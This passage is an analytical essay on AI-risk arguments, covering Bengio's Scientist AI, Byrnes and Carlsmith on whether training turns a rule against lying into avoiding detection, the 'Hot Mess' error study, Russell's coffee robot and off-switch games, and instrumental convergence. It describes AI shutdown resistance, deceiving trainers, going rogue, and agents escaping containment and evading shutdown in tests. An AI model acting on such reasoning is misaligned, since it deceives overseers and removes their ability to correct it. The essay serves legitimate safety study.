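*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that a system can learn enough from observation alone. Two things may be correlated because one causes the other, because something else causes both, or because of how the data were selected. A system cannot tell which explanation is right without assumptions about causes, or actions that test them. This limitation is less serious if the data include other people's experiments. A system that reads the results of a randomised drug trial can learn what the drug does without giving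 it to anybody. For new questions, though, someone has to decide which experiments to run, and an AI that plans and carries them out is acting on the world.

Yann LeCun, who had debated with Russell in 2019 whether machines would resist being switched off, objected to the whole approach. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his response to Bengio's speech at a summit in Delhi. "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective," LeCun wrote. He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but for the opposite reason, that they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He would build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, including safety guardrails.

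LeCun's first sentence is true if "objective" includes the measure that developers use in training, since Bengio's system would have to be trained for accuracy, but false if the word means a goal about the world. A weather model is useful to farmers, and giving it a goal of making it rain would not make it more useful. LeCun's own design also assumes that people can write down the goals and guardrails without leaving out anything important. It closely resembles the machine described in premises 2 and 3, because it must by construction fulfil its stated objective.

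### Building agents on purpose

The more practical objection to goal-free AI is that people want AI to do things for them. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio accepted that the world is demanding and building agents. He sees two uses for his predictor alongside them. It could check other systems' actions, since a prediction that an action will cause harm is enough reason to block it. It could also become the core of an agent. A program would use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to meet a safety goal, then choose accordingly.

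Suppose that someone asks such an agent to sell a house within a month, and that the program rules out any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. The predictor's estimates, all invented here, might be these:

| Action | Sells the house in a month | Injures someone | Cheats the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise more widely | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cut the price | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Hide the plans for a motorway next door | 95% | 0% | 90% |

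The agent cuts the price if the safety question counts cheating the buyer as harm, but hides the plans if the person who wrote the question thought only of injuries. The predictor's answers are equally honest in both cases, and it has no goal of selling houses. Bengio's design protects against hidden goals that the predictor might otherwise have picked up in training, but not against a narrow goal that a person types in. He told Wiblin that his guarantees do not cover people who use AI to do harm.

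Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, far less than the billions that a model at the scale of the leading ones would cost. Wiblin asked why the big companies had not taken up the idea if, as Bengio believes, it might make systems both safer and more capable. Bengio answered that they are so busy competing that they put all their resources into small changes to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

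Meanwhile those companies have been building agents. Wiblin's introduction describes them as trying to have AI models design their own successors as soon as possible. By September 2026, Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, was writing about agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. These incidents show that people will build systems that pursue a task persistently enough to get round obstacles, though we can't infer from them how often agents behave this way.

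Carlsmith also takes the commercial argument for long-term goals more seriously than any other, though he thinks people can infer too much from it. A company may want an AI that works towards results over several years, but it has little reason to want one that cares about the whole future of the universe. Many useful jobs, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour, need no long-term goal. And an AI that pursues a five-year plan because someone asked it to may not care about the plan for its own sake; another copy with different instructions would pursue something else. Carlsmith compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it.

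Long-term goals might also arise by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange preferences, and that at least one of them will probably be open-ended, so that the AI can always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. If an AI has n independent preferences and each has a probability q of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is

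1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an AI has 50 preferences and each has an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 92%. Carlsmith replies that an AI might have only a few preferences, perhaps just some odd version of "reward". He also denies that one open-ended preference is enough, because the AI's other motives may outweigh it.

### What training makes of a rule against lying

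Suppose, then, that people do build agents that pursue long-term results. Two recent accounts differ over whether anything else will restrain them.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI which founds companies or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and that there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds actions that work. It could be imitating what a skilled person would do, or it could be consequentialist, meaning that it wants certain results and searches for actions that bring them about. Byrnes thinks that language models owe nearly all their capabilities to imitation, and are not ruthless because most of the people they imitate are not. But he expects superintelligence to need the full power of consequentialism, whether developers add it to language models or get it from some other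 kind of AI.

In his account, consequentialist algorithms turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. A system that learns "it's good if the human is happy" ends up looking for ways to guarantee that happiness, such as drugging the human by force. A system that starts with "it's bad to lie" ends up learning "it's bad to get caught lying" instead.

A small calculation shows how that second change could happen. Suppose that a successful lie earns a system 10 points of reward, and that its trainers take away 20 points whenever they catch one. If they catch a fraction q of its lies, the average reward for lying is

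10 − 20q.

At a detection rate of 60%, the expected payoff from lying is −2, so training discourages it. At 30%, the payoff is +4, so training encourages the system to lie, especially in ways its trainers miss. Even if the trainers caught every lie during training, a system that avoids lying and one that avoids getting caught would receive the same reward.

Carlsmith wants AI that follows instructions and firmly rejects certain options, including deception and resistance to shutdown. It would refuse any action that involves lying, without calculating whether the lie would be useful. He doesn't think a safe AI needs long-term goals that we would be happy to see it pursue without limit. Such goals would have to be almost exactly right, and even an AI that had them would take control from people to achieve them.

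In his framework, an AI's choice depends on how much it wants the power it could gain by going rogue (A), how much it dislikes the ways of getting it (I), how badly it wants to avoid failing (F), and how satisfied it is with the best acceptable option (S). Put very simply, with p as the chance of success, it goes rogue if

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S.

Let A be 100, F 50, I 20 and S 60 (again, invented figures). With a 95% chance of success, the left side is 72.5, which is more than S, so the AI goes rogue. If its developers limit its options so that the chance falls to 70%, the left side drops to 35 and the AI does not go rogue. Doubling I to 40 also prevents it from going rogue, even with a 95% chance of success, because the left side is then 52.5. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligence could take over so easily, and in so many ways, that almost any ambition would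 be enough to make it go rogue. He considers that a poor assumption for the less powerful systems that people will have to make safe first.

Byrnes and Carlsmith agree more than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that an AI working hard for a result will come into tension with any rule that gets in its way. An AI that must make money without lying, for example, may make true but misleading statements, a problem alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. They disagree about what training turns the rule into. Carlsmith puts some weight on language models learning concepts such as honesty from human writing before anyone rewards them for results. He admits that a model might have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it, but thinks a concept it already has is more likely to shape its motives than one it would have to invent. He also notes that fairly simple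 training has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to new situations.

Byrnes expects this inheritance to fade. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they build up new sciences as humanity did. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks it would have to be whether the ideas worked. As this selection continued, the influence of the original human text would shrink. If that influence fell by 1% each year, for example, about 5% would be left after 300 years.

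But the models might keep what they learned from people if it stayed useful, or if the ideas were also selected for honesty. Humans invented science by pursuing results, and Byrnes says that evolution made them less than ruthless by giving them social instincts. A commenter asked why a language model could not likewise become a consequentialist with human-like goals. The commenter thought developers would probably make a ruthless one by accident in practice, and noted that reinforcement learning already accounts for a growing share of training. That growth weakens Byrnes's claim that capabilities come almost entirely from imitation, and makes present models more like the systems he fears.

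Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, does not claim that firm motives would make AI systems with alien drives safe. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems to turn down chances to gain power when they are smarter than people, and he wants to move quickly to a better arrangement.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

An AI with a bad goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. If more capable models instead make mistakes that point nowhere in particular, that would count against premise 3. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into two parts:

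error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after we average all the attempts, and variance is how much the attempts scatter around that average. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, they recorded which of a set of tests the model's code passed on each attempt. Take just one test, and suppose that a weak model passes it on 20% of attempts and a strong one on 90%:

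| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Strong model | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The strong model makes an eighth as many errors but has a much higher error-incoherence score. For a single test, this score always equals the pass rate. Over many tests the two can differ, since a model that always passes some tests and always fails the rest scores 0.

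The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about AI risk. The clearest result was that errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

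Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Small networks were also trained to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

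Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by forum user RobertM, disputes this. RobertM notes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also found the evidence on size weaker than the abstract implied. In another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

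The researchers also defended their view on theoretical grounds, arguing that only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complex system could behave would optimise a fixed objective. RobertM replied, borrowing text from Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and training produces those anyway.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the work implied, especially for superintelligence. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written hastily. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence is inconsistent, and that their finding about long tasks is their most robust.

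Even that finding may partly result from the questions used. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a long chain can lead to any of them. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning, whichever model produced them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

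The part of the study most relevant to a system with a narrow objective is the qualification that, in the researchers' view, the training objective in all these tasks was close to what people wanted. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap and the variance, but not the second gap. Suppose that a badly chosen objective adds 4 units of squared bias, the only bias present, and that the variance falls from 16 units to 1 as the model improves. Its total error drops from 20 to 5, while its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, drops from 80% to 20%. The better model makes fewer mistakes, but most of those that remain come from following the objective as its designers wrote it.

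## A narrow objective and the off switch

A badly chosen objective would matter much less if people could always switch the system off. In a 1951 radio talk that Russell quotes, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That may not be easy with a machine like Omohundro's chess robot, which can't win games when it is off. Russell tells a similar story about a robot that fetches coffee. The coffee example is simple enough that we can work out exactly when a narrow objective gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown.

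### The coffee robot

As Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being switched off only because it can't deliver the coffee once it is off. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything, and that there is a 5% chance somebody in the office will switch it off first. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected utility is 0.95.

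The robot could also disable the person first. Let q be the probability that the attempt fails, which means no coffee, and let c be the cost of trying, such as a delay that lets the coffee cool. Disabling the person is the better choice when

(1 − q) − c > 0.95, or q + c < 0.05.

If the attempt has a 1% chance of failing and lowers the value of the outcome by 0.01, its expected value is 0.98 and the robot goes ahead. If it has a 4% chance of failing and lowers the value by 0.02, its expected value is 0.94 and the robot leaves the person alone. In Russell's version, q and c are both zero because the robot has a button that always disables the person without lowering the value. The robot then presses the button however small the chance of shutdown. If either q or c is above zero, the robot's choice depends on the size of that chance. For example, if the chance of shutdown were one in a thousand,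 a c of 0.002 would be enough to deter the robot.

The calculation requires a robot that values only coffee, plans far enough ahead to consider the switch, and has an easy and reliable way to stop the person from using it. In one set of Russell's lecture slides, the robot also Tasers all the other Starbucks customers, presumably because a queue could keep it from getting the coffee.

### Zador's doubts about killing

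Russell used the example in a public argument that began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. Like Pinker, they argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. They pointed out that female Asian elephants are very intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They concluded that AI doesn't need a survival instinct.

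LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and Russell replied in the comments that a robot would resist shutdown even without that instinct. A forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, records the exchange.

Zador questioned whether disabling the human would be the robot's best option. Unless the robot were omnipotent, people might retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing. If it were omnipotent, it would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador compared killing to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct but unnatural answer.

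Retaliation would raise q and c, so Zador is right that the robot's choice depends on the numbers. Russell replied that disabling the human was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that he had reached this result without giving the robot any emotions. He added that he was trying to avoid, among other things, a robot nobody could ever switch off. The force field would hurt no one at first, but people would have no way to stop the robot if its objective turned out to be wrong. Retaliation would also deter a more capable robot less, since greater capability would usually lower both the chance of failure and the cost.

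### One coffee or a thousand

LeCun's first reply was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has brought the coffee, so people can then turn it off. This is correct if the objective is bounded, meaning that the system can complete it. After delivery, the robot keeps its reward of 1 whether or not anyone switches it off, so even a tiny penalty for resisting would deter it.

But the incentive lasts as long as the task, and curing cancer could take decades. Even then, the incentive ends only if the robot is certain that it has finished. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips was never certain, and Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, made the same point about the enchanted broom and its cauldron.

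An open-ended objective has no point at which the system is done, because more is always better. Over a long enough period, even a simple repeated task is similar. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each morning's coffee over 1,000 mornings, and each morning there is a 5% chance that someone switches it off for good. If it leaves people alone, it can expect

0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19 coffees.

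If it permanently removes the threat on the first morning, it can expect 1,000(1 − q) − c. If the attempt has a 50% chance of failure and c is 100 coffees, it is still worth 400, far more than 19. If c were zero, the attempt would be worth making even with a 98% chance of failure. The robot with a single errand would turn down both gambles.

The result also depends on how much the robot cares about the future. If each morning's coffee counted for only half as much as the one before, a free attempt would be worth making only if it failed less than about 10% of the time. The objective is equally narrow in all these cases, but the robot has far more reason to resist shutdown when it cares about many future coffees. One participant in the debate gave the more realistic example of an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market, an objective with no natural end.

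### Safeguards and corrections

LeCun's next reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. People could build cars without brakes, he said, but they don't. For the coffee robot, a safeguard might be a penalty of 1 for injuring anyone. Here is how it would affect three options, with invented chances of failure and costs:

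| Option | Chance of no coffee | Cost | Value without penalty | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 5% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Knock the person out | 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Lock the person out of the room | 2% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The penalty prevents the assault, and anything above 0.03 would have been enough. But the robot now locks the door, because that injures nobody and still scores higher than leaving the person alone. The designers could penalize locking the door too, but the robot might then hide the switch. The penalty also has to be in proportion to what is at stake. For the robot with 1,000 mornings, knocking the person out is worth about 990 coffees and leaving them alone is worth 19, so the penalty would have to be more than about 971.

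Another approach is to reward the robot for being shut down. If the reward is too low, the robot still resists being shut down, and if it is too high, it switches itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says that earlier work could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

LeCun wanted a way to add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared, since he did not expect designers to foresee everything. He compared this to educating children and regulating companies, and thought it would be easier with machines because people can modify them directly. However, a robot that values only coffee loses just as much if someone reprograms it to fetch tea as if someone switches it off. If there is a 5% chance that it will be reprogrammed before it delivers the coffee, the calculation is the same as before.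 LeCun's remedy works if the machine cannot prevent the correction, or if its objective already gives it a reason to accept one.

Russell denied that only stupid people would choose a bad objective. He said companies were already doing it, for example with social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook must have stopped because the objective was wrong, and by then the system was connected to billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, since bad side effects had appeared and people had corrected them.

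The Facebook case supports both of them. It shows that competent engineers can give a powerful system the wrong objective and can later change it. But the system was not planning to stop its engineers, so their success is only weak evidence that they could correct one that was.

LeCun also held that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. People set up fossil-fuel companies to make a profit, not to endanger humanity, and in his view those companies outwitted the rest of the human race for decades. The comparison with AI is loose, because companies are made of people and subject to laws, but it shows that great harm can come from an objective nobody meant to be harmful.

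LeCun's remaining argument was that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. If they didn't, he argued, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. For an expected-utility maximiser, a subgoal matters exactly as much as it contributes to the final goal. Staying on is worth at most 0.05 of a coffee to the robot with one errand, but up to 981 coffees to the robot with 1,000 mornings. LeCun may be right about systems that don't calculate this way, though orangutans are weak evidence about them.

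### What divided the debaters

Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that somebody careless or greedy might release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build a safe one, and he thought people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes as systems became more powerful.

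Towards the end, LeCun said he thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. He thought they differed over the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could modify. He also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. That was reasonable in 2019, but companies now deploy agents, and in tests some language models that were warned of a shutdown have evaded it and kept working.

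Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking at the time of the debate, later judged that both sides were confused, although he often agreed with Russell and Bengio. He thought they should have specified an environment and the objectives an agent in it might have, then discussed how likely power-seeking was to be the best policy or to result from training. This criticism is fair, because Russell proved something about one robot in one office, his opponents mostly replied by describing a different robot or office, and neither side estimated how common such cases would be.

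### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only purpose would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the resulting problems "assistance games". In such a game, the machine's job is to maximise a reward function that only the person knows.

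The off-switch game is a simple example. A robot is considering some act whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the act is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20:

| Robot's choice | If the act is good | If the act is bad | Expected utility |
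|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the act and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person allows the act when it is good and prevents it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which can never be less than the better of acting and switching off:

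E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, even if the robot is very confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

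The original coffee robot is the special case in which the robot is certain that coffee is worth 1, so it can only interpret someone reaching for the switch as making a mistake. It gets 0.95 by waiting and 1 by acting. A robot that is unsure whether the person wants the coffee can treat their reaching for the switch as evidence that they don't.

### What the game assumes

The result depends on the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's objective is clear and the toddler would have trouble telling whether the car was pursuing it.

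The more confident the robot is, the less human error it will tolerate. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the act is good or bad. In the example with +10 and −20, waiting is worth 6 − 14ε, so it is the best choice unless the person is wrong more than about 43% of the time. For Neth's hotel, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. People misspeak, change their minds and deceive themselves, so an error rate of 1.2% is plausible.

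Neth sees a more general problem here. Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about their objective because designers cannot write down the right one. But whether Rob defers depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and the right prior may be just as hard to write down. If Rob starts out nearly certain that people would welcome a scheme that stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange, it may go ahead without asking.

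*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about programming errors. A mistake in the set of reward functions that the machine considers possible can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. For example, if none of those functions gives any value to the colour of the sky, the machine will not learn that the colour matters, however much humans protest. The problem of a narrow objective can therefore recur, because designers who leave something out of an objective may also leave it out of the set of possible reward functions.

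Making the robot extremely uncertain would not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot less confident than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. An assistant that asked about every email would be safe, but few people would keep using it. The paper's basic model also assumes that asking has no downside. If interrupting Alice reduced the payoff by 0.6, Rob would book the hotel without asking, because the benefit of asking is only 0.5.

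The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files, and only it can see whether the code is for an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system the computer has. The payoffs are as follows:

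| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of old or new code and old or new system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user should agree only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant then bypasses the switch half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing. Giving the user more information sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

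A very capable system would probably know many things its overseers did not, so this limitation is likely to be serious. Better knowledge of people could also weaken the incentive to defer. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper, cites a result that a robot acting on its own estimate of what an imperfect person wants can serve that person better than one that simply obeys. The person benefits if the robot's estimate is good, but a robot may be just as confident in a bad estimate.

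Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. If it had another source for the same information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers it too pessimistic to start by assuming an agent that ignores what people want. He thinks arguments for shutdown resistance, including a set of theorems by Thornley, need strong extra assumptions to show that AI threatens humanity. He argues that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. He compares such an agent to his dog, which likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when he asks.

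Unlike the dog, a robot that values only coffee would care about a request to stop only for what it reveals about the coffee or about who is likely to press the switch. The narrow objective supplies the assumption that Thorstad says is missing, but only because the example stipulates it. To predict that real systems will resist shutdown, we also need evidence that their goals leave out people's wishes or give them too little weight to outweigh the benefit of staying on.

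## From useful to pursued: the gap in the instrumental convergence thesis

The coffee robot had a reason to resist shutdown only when resisting took little effort and was likely to work. Premise 5 makes the more general claim that a very capable system will pursue power and survival in ways that harm people. People usually support it with the instrumental convergence thesis.

### The inference in Bostrom's statement

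Bostrom's (2012) thesis is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the paper's abstract, he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents with many different aims "will pursue similar intermediary goals" because those goals are useful to them as means.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, denies that an agent will pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else it could do.

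Gallow also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the delivery. Suppose the trip takes 20 minutes, and a faster vehicle would cut it to 15 but take an hour to build. The vehicle would be useful, but building it would delay the milk by 55 minutes. This goal is as narrow as the paperclip-maker's, and it gives the AI a reason not to gather resources.

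People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power. Gallow points out that this could mean either that having power would be useful to the AI or that pursuing power would be rational for it. The first claim is easier to defend, but only the second helps predict what the AI will do.

Some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then any agent has a use for it. But Gallow notes that cost-free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. If "power" means having more options, it is not always useful, since more options take longer to consider and may make rivals resentful.

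### A salary, a bank robbery and world domination

Thorstad separates the same two claims and adds a third:

- **Goal Realization.** Certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would probably pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

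Goal Pursuit is harder to establish than Goal Realization because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To predict what an agent will do, we have to know what else it cares about and how much.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is harder still to establish because it concerns how far the agent will go. Thorstad wants his salary each month, so he does pursue money. Far fewer people would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

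A small calculation shows how much depends on the agent's other values. Suppose an agent subtracts w points for each unit of harm it does to others, and is certain to succeed at whatever it tries. All the figures are invented:

| Way of getting resources | Gain for the agent's own goals | Harm to others | Value if w = 1 | Value if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a wage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rob a bank | 20 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
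| Take over the world | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −999,000 | 1,000 |

Resources are useful to the agent in every row, as Goal Realization requires. If w is 1, the agent works for a wage. It robs the bank if w is below about 0.38, and takes over the world only if w is below about 0.001. An objective that leaves people out sets w at 0, which is why the paperclip-maker seems so much more dangerous than an agent with even a weak concern for others.

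### Choosing an agent's desires at random

Bostrom's conclusion could still be true even if his inference is invalid, so Gallow tests the conclusion directly. It is easy to find exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to destroy itself, but the thesis concerns what agents are likely to do. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence will have desires and that, unless somebody designs them carefully, we should treat them as a random sample of all possible desires. He then proceeds roughly as follows:

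1. List every way the world could turn out, including everything the agent does. Gallow calls each of these a "world".
2. For each world W, choose a random number D(W) for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. The average is the same for every world, values above the average are as likely as values equally far below it, and the number for one world gives no information about the number for another.
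3. Fix a decision with n options, and work out each option's expected utility, using D as the utility function.
4. Find how often each option comes out best across all the desires the agent might have.

If there were no bias, each of n options would be best 1/n of the time. Gallow calls an option a convergent means if it is best more often than that. This is a weak test, because one of ten options would pass if an agent chose it 15% of the time, and the agent would still probably do something else.

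Gallow proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Each set of desires that favours one option is matched by an equally likely set that favours the other. If the only options are shutting down and carrying on, the agent therefore has a 50% chance of preferring each.

With three or more options, the chances can differ because some options leave more to luck. Suppose the agent can press one of three buttons. Button A leads to one world for certain, B to either of two worlds, and C to any of four. If the values D(W) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of an option's expected utility is the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This gives:

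| Button | Possible worlds | Standard deviation of expected utility | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, for certain | 1.00 | 38% |
| B | Two, 50% each | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | Four, 25% each | 0.50 | 29% |

Gallow's own illustration has the same three percentages. Averaging several worlds tends to cancel out the very good and very bad ones, so button C seldom has an extreme value. Button A is the most likely to be best and the most likely to be worst. Gallow proves that the bias is limited, since each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25% with three options.

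He doubts that this bias leads to the behaviour Bostrom expects. An agent can't easily foresee what it will choose after improving its own mind, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded.

### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several stages, one of which is toward keeping current desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it is certain to choose a. It compares three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If the values it assigns to these worlds come from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the one it values most. Two of the three involve keeping its desires, so the chance that it keeps them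 is two-thirds, though Gallow says only that the chance is more than 50%.

He therefore considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Similar reasoning gives a bias towards having more choices later. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the chance that today's prize is its favorite is one in ten, so it waits nine times out of ten.

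An agent that favours acts that might lead to more choices may still risk death, even though death would end its choices. Gallow's example is a game of Russian roulette. At each turn the agent can stop, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game allows up to nine pulls, the agent has ten plans, from stopping at once to pulling the trigger nine times. If it is equally likely to adopt any of them, it has a 90% chance of starting by pulling the trigger and only about an even chance of surviving the game.

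Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. He adds that even a real bias may matter little in practice. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

These results depend heavily on the condition that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another. Under this condition, an agent might love one world and hate another even if the milk arrives at ten o'clock in both and the only difference is whether the agent has one dollar or two. Such an agent is likely to care about every detail for its own sake, so few things are merely useful to it.

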